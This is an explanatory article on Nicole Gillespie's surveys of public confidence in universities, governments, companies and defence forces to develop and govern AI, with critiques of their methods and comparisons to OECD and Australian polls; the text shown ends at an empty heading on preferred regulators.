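# Nicole Gillespie's surveys on which institutions the public trusts to develop and govern AI

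## The four surveys and what they asked

Nicole Gillespie, a professor who studies trust in organisations, has led four surveys on how much the public trusts artificial intelligence (AI) and the institutions that develop and govern it. On average, respondents have the most confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI for the public's benefit, and much less in governments and commercial companies. Most respondents still want government to help regulate AI.

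Gillespie holds the Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne, and her main co-author, Steve Lockey, is a research fellow there, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. They began the surveys at the University of Queensland with a colleague, Caitlin Curtis, in partnership with the international accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduced all three as experts on trust. They had a practical audience in mind from the start, and in the university's *Trust issues* (2021), Gillespie drew lessons from the results for organisations that use AI, including that they should set up independent ethics boards.

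Few people can inspect an AI system themselves. A patient whose hospital uses software to read scans can't test the software, so she has to rely on her opinion of the hospital and the rules that bind it. A researcher studying trust therefore has reason to ask about hospitals, governments and companies as well as the software.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, to see which attitudes go with trust in AI. The belief that current laws make AI safe, combined with confidence in institutions to use it well, had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and training, and −0.08 for perceived risks. Because the 0.62 combines confidence in institutions with satisfaction with the law, it is hard to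 tell how much is due to the institutions. Confidence alone still has a substantial correlation with trust in AI, at 0.54. Neither number shows that confidence in institutions produces trust in AI, since people who like AI may also come to trust whoever builds it. The researchers caution that their models do not establish causes, although they later call these factors "drivers".

### Trust in a system, confidence in an institution

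Gillespie and Lockey define trust in AI as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", for instance by acting on its output or giving it personal data. This willingness must rest on "positive expectations of how the system will operate". Following this definition closely, they ask respondents how willing they are to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it, each on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing.

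Unlike the trust questions, which ask about willingness to act, the confidence questions ask respondents to judge whether an institution, such as a university, ministry or company, will develop and use AI "in the best interests of the public". That phrase covers both competence and motive. Someone who expects a government department to bungle an AI project and someone who expects it to spy on citizens could both answer "low confidence", so that answer alone doesn't show which worry a respondent has.

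A confidence score for hospitals in these surveys measures trust in what hospitals would do with AI, not general trust in them. A person can trust the army to defend the country and doubt its judgement about software. The two attitudes are probably somewhat correlated, though. More people are willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than AI overall (46%), which Gillespie and colleagues attribute partly to the high trust that medical professionals enjoy in most countries.

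### Who answered

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reports the Australian survey, which collected answers from 2,575 people between 24 June and 21 July 2020. The researchers recruited through a research panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, and matched the sample to official statistics on gender, age and state. They also checked how many respondents had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's pandemic contact-tracing app. The share was 43%, compared with 44% in a survey by the Australian National University. This comparison is relevant because installing a government tracing app takes some trust in government, and a panel of unusually trusting or suspicious people would have distorted the answers about institutions.

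The five-country survey covered 6,054 people in the USA, Canada, Germany, the UK and Australia. Its fieldwork took place in 2020, and the results came out in March 2021. The 17-country survey covered over 17,000 people in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its results came out in 2023. It included the same five countries plus Brazil, China, Estonia, Finland, France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea.

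The 47-country survey is by far the largest. Its 48,340 respondents answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and the report came out in April 2025. Each country contributed between 1,001 and 1,098 people. The researchers chose countries that covered every world region, included leaders in AI, and varied in their scores on an index of responsible AI. They again used panels and matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region.

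People could answer in their own language or in English. Professional translators translated the questions into each language, and different translators then translated them back into English to check for shifts in meaning. This routine check, called back-translation, matters here because languages differ in how they distinguish "confidence" from "trust".

A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points even if it is random, and panel samples are not random, so small differences between countries deserve little weight. Gillespie and colleagues also report that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries, that the samples in three countries were more urban than the population, and that reliable location data did not exist for two countries.

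Education is probably the larger problem. People with a university education made up 51% of respondents, well above their share of the population in many of these countries, and the researchers did not match the samples on education. They found that university-educated people trust AI more, so the samples may overstate trust. The effect on confidence in particular institutions is less clear, though one might expect graduates to think well of universities. The researchers did control for age and education when they compared richer and poorer countries, and the main differences held. But statistical controls cannot supply the views of people who never go online, who are a large part of the population in India and Nigeria.

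The worldwide averages also need some care, because Latvia counts for about as much as India in them. The researchers divide the countries into 17 emerging and 30 advanced economies using the International Monetary Fund's classification, which they adopted after noticing that the answers fell into this pattern. In the advanced economies 39% of people are willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in the emerging economies. Weighting those two figures by the number of countries in each group gives about 46%, which is the published global figure. If the researchers had weighted countries by population, the global figure would be much closer to 57%.

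### Who paid

KPMG has been a partner throughout. The 2020 Australian report lists three university researchers and five KPMG advisers. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 47-country survey, with support from what Gillespie and colleagues call the "Chair in Trust research partnership" between the university and KPMG Australia. Gillespie holds the Chair of Trust, so this looks like a standing relationship rather than a single commission.

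The researchers state that the university team conducted the research independently, and in the University of Melbourne's record of the report, Gillespie and colleagues say the same of the reporting. The University of Queensland gave the study ethics approval. An 18-member advisory group commented at various stages, and three of its members (James Mabbott, Richard Boele and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen) had been among the KPMG advisers in 2020. By the researchers' account, then, people from KPMG, the funder, could comment on the work but did not control it. Readers can use the published question wording and answer breakdowns to see how most of the percentages were derived, so KPMG's commercial interest is a greater concern for the recommendations than for the survey figures.

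### The wording of the questions

To measure confidence to develop and use AI, Lockey and colleagues asked a question that began "How much confidence do you have in each of the following entities" and ended "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". Their question about governing AI had almost the same opening but ended "to regulate and govern AI in the best interests of the public". The near-identical wording makes it possible to compare the answers institution by institution, though one institution was described differently. The list for developing and using AI had "Australian Defence Forces", while the list for governing it had "Australian security and defence agencies", which also includes intelligence services.

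The 2020 survey asked who should regulate AI. Respondents completed the sentence "AI should be regulated by" with as many of these answers as they liked: the government, existing regulators, industry, co-regulation by industry and government, or nobody, because regulation is not needed. Their choices don't measure confidence, because a person can think that regulating AI is the government's job and still expect the government to do it badly.

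In the 47-country survey, respondents instead rated each possible regulator on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Gillespie and colleagues count "somewhat agree" as agreement. The options now included international laws and a dedicated, independent AI regulator. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one kind of AI (generative AI, healthcare AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general), and the question referred to that kind. The confidence question, as published, refers only to "AI".

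Both confidence questions use five levels. In the 47-country survey, these are very low, low, moderate, high and very high. In 2020, the lowest level was "no confidence" and the highest was "complete confidence". Because "complete" is stronger than "very high", some people who would have chosen "very high" may have chosen "high" instead. Adding the top two answers together avoids this problem. The 2020 results also have a category for "don't know" or missing answers, which reached 10% or 11% for research organisations outside universities. The published 47-country results have no such category.

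"High confidence" means the top two answers on the scale, and "at least moderate confidence" adds the middle answer. In 2020, 24% of Australians had high or complete confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI, and another 37% had moderate confidence. The share with confidence in these companies was therefore 24% or 61%, depending on the measure.

Lockey and colleagues used the stricter figure for their headlines, while the later headlines mostly use the looser one. The Australian figure from 2020 was already 61% by the looser count, so a reader who compares the 24% with the 60% that Gillespie and colleagues report for commercial organisations in advanced economies would wrongly conclude that confidence had more than doubled.

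### What changed between the surveys

The table shows which questions and which main institutions appear in the published results of each survey.

| | 2020 Australian survey | Five-country survey | 17-country survey | 47-country survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | | | |
| Confidence to develop and use AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence to govern AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preferred regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
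| **Institutions** | | | | |
| Universities and research institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defence forces | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Healthcare institutions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Big technology companies" |
| Commercial organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2020 lists included more institutions than the table shows. Australians rated eight institutions on developing and using AI, with federal and state government listed separately, and twelve on governing it, including existing regulators and international organisations. The published 47-country results cover five institutions.

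These changes rule out several comparisons. The loss of the question on confidence to govern AI is the most serious. The 17-country survey finished just before ChatGPT came out, so the published results cannot show whether the years of mass AI use since then have changed whom people trust to govern the technology. They also don't show how confidence in defence forces has changed since 2022, and there is no earlier figure for healthcare institutions. Changes in rank are ambiguous too, because an institution can drop a place when a more trusted one is added to the list.

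The new label for technology companies also makes the old and new figures harder to compare. An Australian asked about "technology companies" in 2020 might have thought of a local software firm. Gillespie and colleagues give Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent as examples of "big technology companies", and people in different countries have strong and opposite feelings about these firms. Any difference between the figures would combine a change in opinion with the effect of asking about different companies.

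Universities, governments and commercial organisations stayed on the list, so readers could in principle compare their scores in the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. The researchers drew fresh samples each time, so such a comparison would show changes in populations, not in individuals. They report other trends on this basis. The share of people who see AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who feel worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. They give no trend in their discussion of confidence in institutions.

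When asked in 2020 who should regulate AI, 66% of Australians ticked "the government". Across 47 countries, 69% of people at least somewhat agreed with regulation by national government. These figures aren't directly comparable because the surveys used different response formats and covered different populations.

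## Confidence in institutions to develop and use AI

In the 47-country survey, universities and research institutions rank first in both advanced and emerging economies. Gillespie and colleagues found that 85% of people in advanced economies and 88% in emerging economies have at least moderate confidence in them to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public. Healthcare institutions rank second in advanced economies, while big technology companies rank second in emerging economies. Government ranks last in both groups. The table gives the full breakdown, in percentages of respondents.

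| | Advanced economies: low | Moderate | High | Emerging economies: low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15 | 35 | 50 | 12 | 30 | 58 |
| Healthcare institutions | 22 | 37 | 41 | 20 | 33 | 47 |
| Big technology companies | 36 | 34 | 30 | 16 | 29 | 55 |
| Commercial organisations | 40 | 37 | 23 | 25 | 36 | 39 |
| Government | 42 | 32 | 26 | 35 | 26 | 39 |

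People in emerging and advanced economies have nearly the same confidence in universities and healthcare institutions. They differ most on big technology companies, in which 55% of people in emerging economies have high confidence, against 30% in advanced economies. Respondents rated their own country's universities, healthcare institutions and government, but the researchers' examples of technology companies are all American or Chinese, so most people were probably rating foreign firms.

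Universities also build little of the AI that people use. Among employees who use AI at work, 73% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, which are all made by companies. Few respondents can have much experience with AI from a university, so I suspect their answers mostly reflect their opinion of universities in general. If so, the 85% is a weak guide to how people would feel about a university that ran a widely used chatbot.

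### How the cut-off changes the ranking

In advanced economies, whether people have least confidence in government or in commercial organisations depends on whether moderate confidence is counted. 58% have at least moderate confidence in government, compared with 60% for commercial organisations, which puts government last. Commercial organisations rank last when only high confidence is counted, with 23% against government's 26%.

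The order flips because opinion on government is more divided. More people have high confidence in government than in commercial organisations, but slightly more also have low confidence (42% against 40%), and fewer are in the middle. Subtracting the low share from the high share gives −16 for government and −17 for commercial organisations, nearly a tie. With samples this large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so Gillespie and colleagues set minimum effect sizes for the differences they report. A gap of two or three points between institutions probably isn't worth much attention.

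Government ranks last more clearly in emerging economies than in advanced ones. In emerging economies, it ties with commercial organisations on high confidence, at 39%, but more people have low confidence in government (35%) than in commercial organisations (25%). The top-ranked institution in each group stays the same whichever cut-off is used. Even for universities, only half of people in advanced economies have high confidence.

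### Earlier rankings

Universities also ranked first in the 17-country survey in late 2022, when 82% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in them. Defence forces came second with 77%, followed by technology companies with 71%, and government and commercial organisations with 63% each. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the later ones, partly because only four of the 17 countries were emerging economies.

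Institutions ranked in a similar order in the 2020 Australian survey. The University of Queensland's *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence* reported that more than 81% of Australians had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations. Commercial organisations came last, with 37% of respondents having no or low confidence in them. The 47-country results leave out defence forces, so their high ranking is based on data up to 2022.

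### Do profit motives explain the low scores of companies?

The researchers attribute the low scores of commercial organisations to people's doubts about their motives. In the five-country survey, 62% of respondents thought companies innovate with AI for financial gain, and 32% thought they do so for society's benefit. Among Australians in 2020, 76% believed that commercial organisations use AI for financial gain rather than societal benefit. The University of Queensland researchers suggested that this may be why Australians had the least confidence in these organisations.

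This is plausible, particularly because the confidence question refers to the public's best interests. But seeing a profit motive does not always lead to low confidence. If 76% of Australians saw a financial motive and only 37% had no or low confidence, then at least 39% saw the motive and did not give a low rating. These people may think that a company can both make money from AI and serve the public, or that the law will restrain it.

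The profit motive also only partly explains the rankings. Technology companies seek profit as much as banks and retailers do, yet they scored eight points higher in the 17-country survey. Government doesn't seek profit, but it scored no better than commercial organisations. Perceived competence could account for some of this, since people may expect technology companies to build AI that works and ministries to struggle to do so.

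### Why confidence in defence forces might be high

Limited research on public attitudes to military AI helps to explain why people who worry about AI still have so much confidence in armies to use it. Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*, held four online focus groups in May 2022 with 20 members of the British public. They asked what participants understood by AI in defence, how much they trusted it and when they found its use acceptable, then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

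One theme was "trust in AI versus trust in the organisation". People who separate the two can dislike military AI and still have confidence in the armed forces to handle it sensibly. Participants generally opposed letting AI make a final decision in any defence setting, and they wanted someone to be accountable for what a system did. A survey respondent who assumes that officers will stay in charge could have high confidence in defence forces and low trust in AI without contradiction.

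Another possibility is that respondents had different kinds of military AI in mind. The term covers logistics software and network defence as well as weapons that select targets, and the survey question mentioned none of these. Someone thinking of supply trucks would presumably answer more favourably than someone thinking of armed drones. Hadlington and colleagues also found that participants had many misconceptions, and that many assumed the armed forces were already using a range of AI technologies. They traced these beliefs to reputable sources, mass media and conspiracy theories.

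I suspect the 77% mostly reflects general trust in the armed forces, together with the absence of a profit motive. The focus groups included only twenty people in one country, so they can suggest explanations but can't establish them. Testing them would require a larger survey that measured general trust in the armed forces and specified how AI would be used.

### From confidence in institutions to trust in AI

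Gillespie and colleagues argue that confidence in institutions supports trust in AI. Their simplest evidence is a correlation of 0.54 between the two, which means that differences in confidence account statistically for about 29% of the variation in trust (0.54 squared). Confidence has a similar correlation with accepting AI (0.52) and a weaker one with using it (0.40).

People who have confidence in institutions may also expect more benefits from AI or know more about it. The researchers used a structural equation model to try to separate these influences. The model combines answers to related questions into underlying scores, allowing for measurement error, and then estimates how strongly each score predicts trust while holding the others constant.

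The institutional factor combines confidence in institutions with satisfaction with the law. If two people expect the same benefits and risks from AI and know the same amount about it, but one scores one standard deviation higher on this factor, the model predicts that this person's trust in AI will be 0.62 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average.

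The model also links trust to acceptance of AI, with a coefficient of 0.43. The indirect coefficient for institutions, through trust, is therefore about 0.27 (0.62 times 0.43), and adding the direct coefficient of 0.17 gives a total of about 0.44. The total for expected benefits is about 0.32 (0.23 times 0.43, plus a direct 0.22). Institutions have the largest total coefficient for acceptance as well, but their lead over benefits is much smaller than for trust.

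Institutions, benefits, knowledge and risks together explain 79% of the variation in trust, which is high for a survey of attitudes. Some of this may come from overlap between the questions. The trust score includes whether people perceive AI systems as trustworthy, measured partly by whether they think AI applications are "safe and secure to use". The institutional score includes whether they think current rules make AI use safe. Someone who believes that AI is safe would tend to score high on both, and this would appear in the model as a strong link between institutions and trust.

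The larger difficulty is that each respondent answered only once, so the data can't show whether confidence in institutions raises trust in AI or the reverse. The researchers based the causal directions in their model on earlier theory. A third factor could also produce both answers, such as a tendency to trust nearly everything or to choose the upper end of any scale. The researchers report that the model fits the data well and resembles the one in their 17-country report. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but a model with some of the causal directions reversed could fit just as well.

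Changes over time, though only a rough check, give little support to the idea that better opinions of safeguards raise trust in AI. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the average belief that safeguards are adequate stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. In South Korea, belief in safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. One would expect a strong effect to produce some increase there, although other influences may have cancelled it out. These figures also cover only opinions of safeguards, not confidence in institutions.

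Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they describe the same AI system to everyone, randomly tell some people that a university built it and others that a technology company did, and compare how willing the two groups are to rely on it. In the 47-country survey, Gillespie and colleagues randomly varied the kind of AI but not the institution behind it.

### Surveys from 2026

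Later surveys by other organisations support the low ranking of companies in advanced economies but cast some doubt on the low ranking of government. In 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, asked 1,504 Australian adults how trustworthy various organisations are in "how they protect and use your personal information". Respondents most often called health service providers trustworthy (74%), followed by government agencies (68%), financial institutions (59%) and education providers (57%). Technology companies scored 17%, retailers 10% and AI companies 4%.

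Government ranks near the top in this survey but last in Gillespie's results for advanced economies. The choice of cut-off can't explain the difference, because including people who chose the neutral answer raises government agencies to about 85% and technology companies to only about 40%.

The wording is a likelier explanation. A person may trust the tax office to keep her records safe without trusting it to build an AI system that decides whom to audit. Other answers in the OAIC survey support this. Although 64% of Australians are comfortable with one agency sharing their information with another to deliver a service they requested, only 24% are comfortable with agencies linking information in a way that identifies them, and only 12% with agencies linking it without telling them at the time. Government AI systems may well need to link data in these ways, so the 68% doesn't show that Australians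 would welcome them.

The result for education providers also does not directly contradict the first-place ranking of universities, because education providers include schools and training colleges, and running a research laboratory is a different task from protecting student records.

The wording matters less for companies because their trust figures are so low. In Australia, 78% of people called AI companies untrustworthy with personal information. The share calling technology companies trustworthy was 21% in 2020, 39% in 2023 and 17% in 2026, so 2023 may have been the unusual year. British opinion also seems unfriendly. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United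 States in which distrust extends to the technology executives who promote AI.

These polls give some reason to doubt that 64% of people in advanced economies would still express at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, as they did around the end of 2024. But none of the polls repeats Gillespie's question, and people can dislike a company without expecting it to misuse AI. In the OAIC survey, the same respondents were four times as likely to call "technology companies" trustworthy as to call "AI companies" trustworthy, so a future survey that asked about "AI companies" would probably find less confidence even if opinions had not changed.

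## How confidence differs between countries

Countries differ most in how much confidence people have in government and big technology companies to develop and use AI. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 50% to 67% of respondents lack confidence in their government in 13 countries: Argentina, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain and the USA. In China, India, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, 65% to 90% have confidence in their government. Both groups include advanced and emerging economies, so national wealth explains little of the difference in confidence in government.

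The 65% to 90% range probably counts only people with high confidence, although the accompanying chart also counts those with moderate confidence. On average, 58% of people in the 30 advanced economies have at least moderate confidence in government. Nine of those economies are on the low-confidence list, and the other 21 must average between 61% and 69%. If the range included moderate confidence, a country at 65% would be typical of those 21, and the researchers would have had little reason to highlight it.

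A country's wealth matters more for confidence in big technology companies. Over 90% of people in China, Egypt, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia have at least moderate confidence in them. The share is 60% in France and 46% in New Zealand, with the UK, Sweden, the USA, Denmark, Canada and Australia in between. Americans are among the least confident, while Indians and Nigerians are highly confident in companies that are mostly foreign to them, so pride in home-grown firms can't fully explain the differences.

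The 17-country survey found similar extremes in late 2022. Low confidence in government was most common in South Africa (52%), the USA (49%), Japan (47%) and the UK (45%). High confidence was most common in China (86%), India (70%) and Singapore (60%).

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) combined confidence in developing AI and in governing it when they reported that survey's results by country. In China, 99% of people had at least moderate confidence in government, compared with 73% in Finland, 71% in Estonia and 70% in Brazil. Finns had more confidence in government than in companies (60% to 64%), while Estonians rated government and technology companies almost equally. Confidence in universities, international research organisations and defence forces varied less, ranging from 79% to 93% across Australia, Canada, France, Finland and Estonia.

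### General trust as an explanation

The researchers' main explanation is that people's confidence in institutions over AI follows their general trust in those institutions. Someone who thinks her government is honest and competent will expect it to handle AI well too, even if she knows nothing about its AI projects. As evidence, the researchers report correlations between the two of 0.57 and 0.62 in the five-country survey, and 0.80 and 0.82 in the 17-country survey.

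A correlation of 1 would mean that the two answers always rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Squaring these correlations shows that general trust statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in the five-country survey and about two-thirds in the 17-country survey.

Part of this increase probably comes from pooling more varied countries. The first five countries were all rich Western democracies. The later survey added countries such as China, where confidence in government is extremely high, and South Africa, where it is low. If general trust differs between countries in the same way, pooling them raises the correlation even if the link between the two attitudes is no stronger within any country.

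Pooling countries seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the correlation is 0.60 within every country, the national averages are perfectly correlated, and a quarter of all variation in the answers is between countries, then the pooled correlation is 0.70 (three-quarters of 0.60, plus a quarter of 1). To reach 0.80, half of all variation would have to be between countries, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes. Changes in measurement may explain some of the rest. For instance, averaging each person's answers about developing and governing AI would raise the correlation by removing some random noise.

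### Testing the explanation with the OECD survey

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has since run a large survey of general trust. It covered 33 member countries and five candidates for membership, mostly between September and November 2025. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that, on average across the member countries, 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government (6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10) and 43% have low or no trust. Only eight countries have a majority with high or moderately high trust: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland.

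These results broadly match those for AI. Nine of the 13 countries with low confidence in government over AI took part in the OECD survey in 2025, and none has a majority that trusts the government. The USA did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* used the same question and found that 27% of Americans trust the federal government, which would rank the USA 31st out of 39 countries. Norway, one of the six countries with high confidence in government over AI, has one of the highest levels of general trust in government, at 57%.

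The high ranking of defence forces in the earlier surveys also fits the pattern of general trust, since people in the OECD survey trust the armed forces, police and courts most. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) also reports that people trust the civil service and local government more than national government. A question about "government" may therefore make people think of politicians and produce lower scores than a question about the agencies that would run most AI systems.

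The OECD also asked how confident people are that government agencies using AI will achieve six outcomes. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% are confident that AI will produce better-tailored services and 42% that it will cut costs. Fewer are confident that humans will keep control of critical decisions (37%), that people will be treated fairly (35%), that agencies will be open about their use of AI (34%) or that they will protect personal information (32%). On average, 35% are confident about none of the six.

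The OECD labels that last group "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of its members. The group includes people who expect AI to fail at everything, but also anyone who gives a neutral answer or says "don't know" to all six questions. These answers make up as much as a quarter of the replies, so many people in the group may be undecided.

People who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, as Gillespie's explanation predicts. But there is little relationship between trust and optimism when countries are compared. South Korea, Switzerland and Australia combine high trust with optimism about AI. The Australian Government's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* reports general trust of 51% in Australia and above-average confidence on all six measures. But in Norway and Iceland, where most people trust the government, over 40% have low confidence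 in its use of AI.

Norway is the hardest country for the general trust explanation to account for, because it scores so well in Gillespie's survey. Its results in the Gillespie and OECD surveys may differ because the questions were worded differently. People can easily answer a broad question about acting "in the best interests of the public" from their overall opinion of government, while a question about fairness or data protection requires a judgement about AI. The samples also differed, since some Norwegians answered the OECD survey on paper, and they may be less comfortable with technology than people who join online panels.

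Other answers suggest that some doubts are specific to AI. About 52% of people in OECD countries think that public agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% are confident that agencies using AI will protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse. The two questions differ, since an honest agency can still be hacked, but general trust alone can't easily explain a 20-point gap.

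The OECD also used regression to find which opinions of government are associated with optimism about its use of AI. The belief that government will regulate new technologies appropriately had the strongest association. People with this belief are confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people. Part of this difference may arise because the two questions cover nearly the same thing, since the regulation question uses AI as its example of a new technology. Trust in the national government has a smaller association with optimism.

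General trust can also change quickly. In Japan, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in government rose by 22 points between 2021 and 2025, so the low Japanese confidence that Gillespie measured at the end of 2024 may already be out of date. Brazil's 70% in the 17-country survey predates the 2022 election and the change of government that followed. If confidence over AI partly reflects opinions of whoever is in power, a country's position can change even if its government keeps using AI in the same way.

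### Age, education and sex

The general trust explanation also doesn't fit the differences by age. Older people trust national government slightly more than younger people do, but they are much less optimistic about its use of AI. Among people under 30, 24% have no confidence in any of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. Older people's lower optimism is more likely to come from unfamiliarity with AI than from distrust of government.

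Education fits the explanation better, because highly educated people have more trust in government and 28% of them have no confidence in its use of AI, compared with 42% of people with little formal education. In Gillespie's survey, graduates, younger people and richer people are more willing to trust AI. Opinions of the law differ especially widely by income, with 69% of high earners thinking that current rules for AI are sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners.

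The two surveys' findings on sex differences appear to conflict. In the OECD survey, 38% of women and 31% of men have no confidence in any of the outcomes, while Gillespie and colleagues report no differences between men and women on their main measures. This may be because they report only differences that account for at least 3% of the variation in answers, and a seven-point gap between men and women accounts for only about 0.5%.

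### Guarded answers in authoritarian states

The OECD survey can't be used to check the highest scores for government, because China, India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE did not take part. Some people in authoritarian states may be afraid to criticise the government, even in an anonymous survey. Their answers would then overstate both their general trust in government and their confidence in how it handles AI.

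Researchers can estimate this effect with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing trust in the government. Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so no individual has to reveal an opinion on the sensitive statement. If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

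List experiments in China suggest that people overstate their trust in the government and its leaders by about 4 to nearly 30 percentage points, with the largest estimates coming from online samples like Gillespie's. *Making the List* (2022) reports that a majority of people in China still trust the central government after allowing for overstatement. These experiments were not about trust in AI, so they offer only a rough correction. Taking 30 points off a score of 90% would leave 60%, still higher than in any of the 13 countries where half or more lack confidence. China would probably still rank above the USA and Greece, but its lead over Norway could disappear.

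Guarded answers could also distort the correlations used to support the general trust explanation. If frightened respondents rate the government highly on every question, general trust and confidence over AI will appear more closely linked than they are. If they are guarded about general trust but speak freely about AI, the link will appear weaker than it is. Xiaobo Lü, Wenhui Yang and colleagues found in their study of political trust in China that it is hard to predict whether such bias will inflate or weaken an estimated relationship. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.82 therefore need more caution than the lower ones from five democracies.

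Fear is a less convincing explanation for technology companies' high scores. Indians and Nigerians have little reason to fear criticising Apple or Meta in a survey. But some people in China may see criticising Huawei or Tencent as close to criticising the state.

### Rating habits

The gap in high confidence between emerging and advanced economies is 25 points for big technology companies but only 8 for universities. Rating habits are probably not the main reason for these gaps. People in some countries tend to choose the top of any scale, while people elsewhere stay near the middle, but this would affect the scores of every institution. Even if it explained the whole gap for universities and added the same amount to the gap for technology companies, about 17 points of the latter would remain.

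A habit of agreeing with everything doesn't explain the high confidence in some countries either. In India, where confidence in institutions is very high, only 48% of people agree that AI needs regulation, the lowest share in the 47 countries. Rating habits could still account for small differences between countries, and they make it risky to compare a single score from Japan with one from Brazil. They matter much less when the same people rate several institutions, because a generous rater scores all of them higher.

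### Educated respondents in emerging economies

Graduates are most overrepresented in the samples from emerging economies. Gillespie and colleagues report that 87% of their respondents in India had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt, 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, compared with 31% in Germany. The samples from emerging economies therefore probably exaggerate how favourable public opinion is there.

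The researchers controlled for age and education, so the number of graduates alone is unlikely to explain the differences between countries. In India, though, those controls are based on only about 130 respondents without degrees.

To gauge the effect of this bias, suppose 90% of the Indian sample has at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, and only 15% of Indian adults have degrees. If people without degrees were 20 points less confident than graduates, the national figure would be about 76%. The gap would have to be about 36 points to bring that figure down to 64%, the average for advanced economies. A 36-point gap is possible but large, so Indians as a whole are probably more confident in these companies than people in most rich countries, though by less than the published figures suggest.

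The OECD survey is only a partial check on this problem, because it also relied mostly on online samples that were not random. Comparisons between countries with similar politics and similar panels, such as Norway and the USA, are the most reliable. The finding that confidence in technology companies is high in emerging economies and low in English-speaking countries also holds, because none of the biases seems large enough to explain the whole difference. The exact order of China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE is unreliable, since guarded answers and educated samples could have raised each country's score by a different amount.

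## Who people trust to govern AI, and who they think should regulate it

People mostly trust the same institutions to govern AI as to develop and use it. In the 17-country survey in late 2022, between 76% and 79% of people had at least moderate confidence in universities, international research organisations and defence forces to govern AI. Technology companies, government and commercial organisations scored between 60% and 66%. Technology companies' score dropped most between the two questions, from 71% for developing and using AI to at most 66% for governing it, while universities' score may have dropped by only three points.

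In the five-country survey, people had less confidence in every type of institution to govern AI than to develop and use it. The 2020 Australian survey had one important exception to this pattern. The table compares the two answers, as percentages of respondents, for the institutions that appeared in both questions.

| | High confidence: develop and use | High confidence: govern | At least moderate: develop and use | At least moderate: govern |
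|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 55 | 45 | 86 | 82 |
| Defence forces (for governing, "security and defence agencies") | 51 | 46 | 81 | 77 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations | 37 | 27 | 70 | 63 |
| Technology companies | 34 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Federal government | 28 | 32 | 65 | 68 |
| State government | 27 | 28 | 64 | 63 |
| Commercial organisations | 24 | 19 | 61 | 52 |

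Lockey and colleagues write that Australians "generally" have less confidence in institutions to govern AI than to develop it, which is true of most of the institutions listed. But Australians had slightly more confidence in their federal government to govern AI than to develop it, and about the same confidence in state government to do either. This makes sense because governments ordinarily make and enforce rules rather than build software. Technology companies would be judging their own products if they governed AI, which could explain why confidence in them is 12 points lower for governing AI than for developing it on the looser measure.

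The Australian respondents also rated some bodies only on governing AI. Independent, government-funded bodies did best, with 34% of respondents reporting high confidence and 72% at least moderate confidence. Existing regulators followed with 29% and 70%, then an "AI partnership" with 27% and 65%, and international organisations with 25% and 61%. An unusually large share (41%) had moderate confidence in existing regulators, perhaps because many people know little about what regulators do.

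### Preferred regulators

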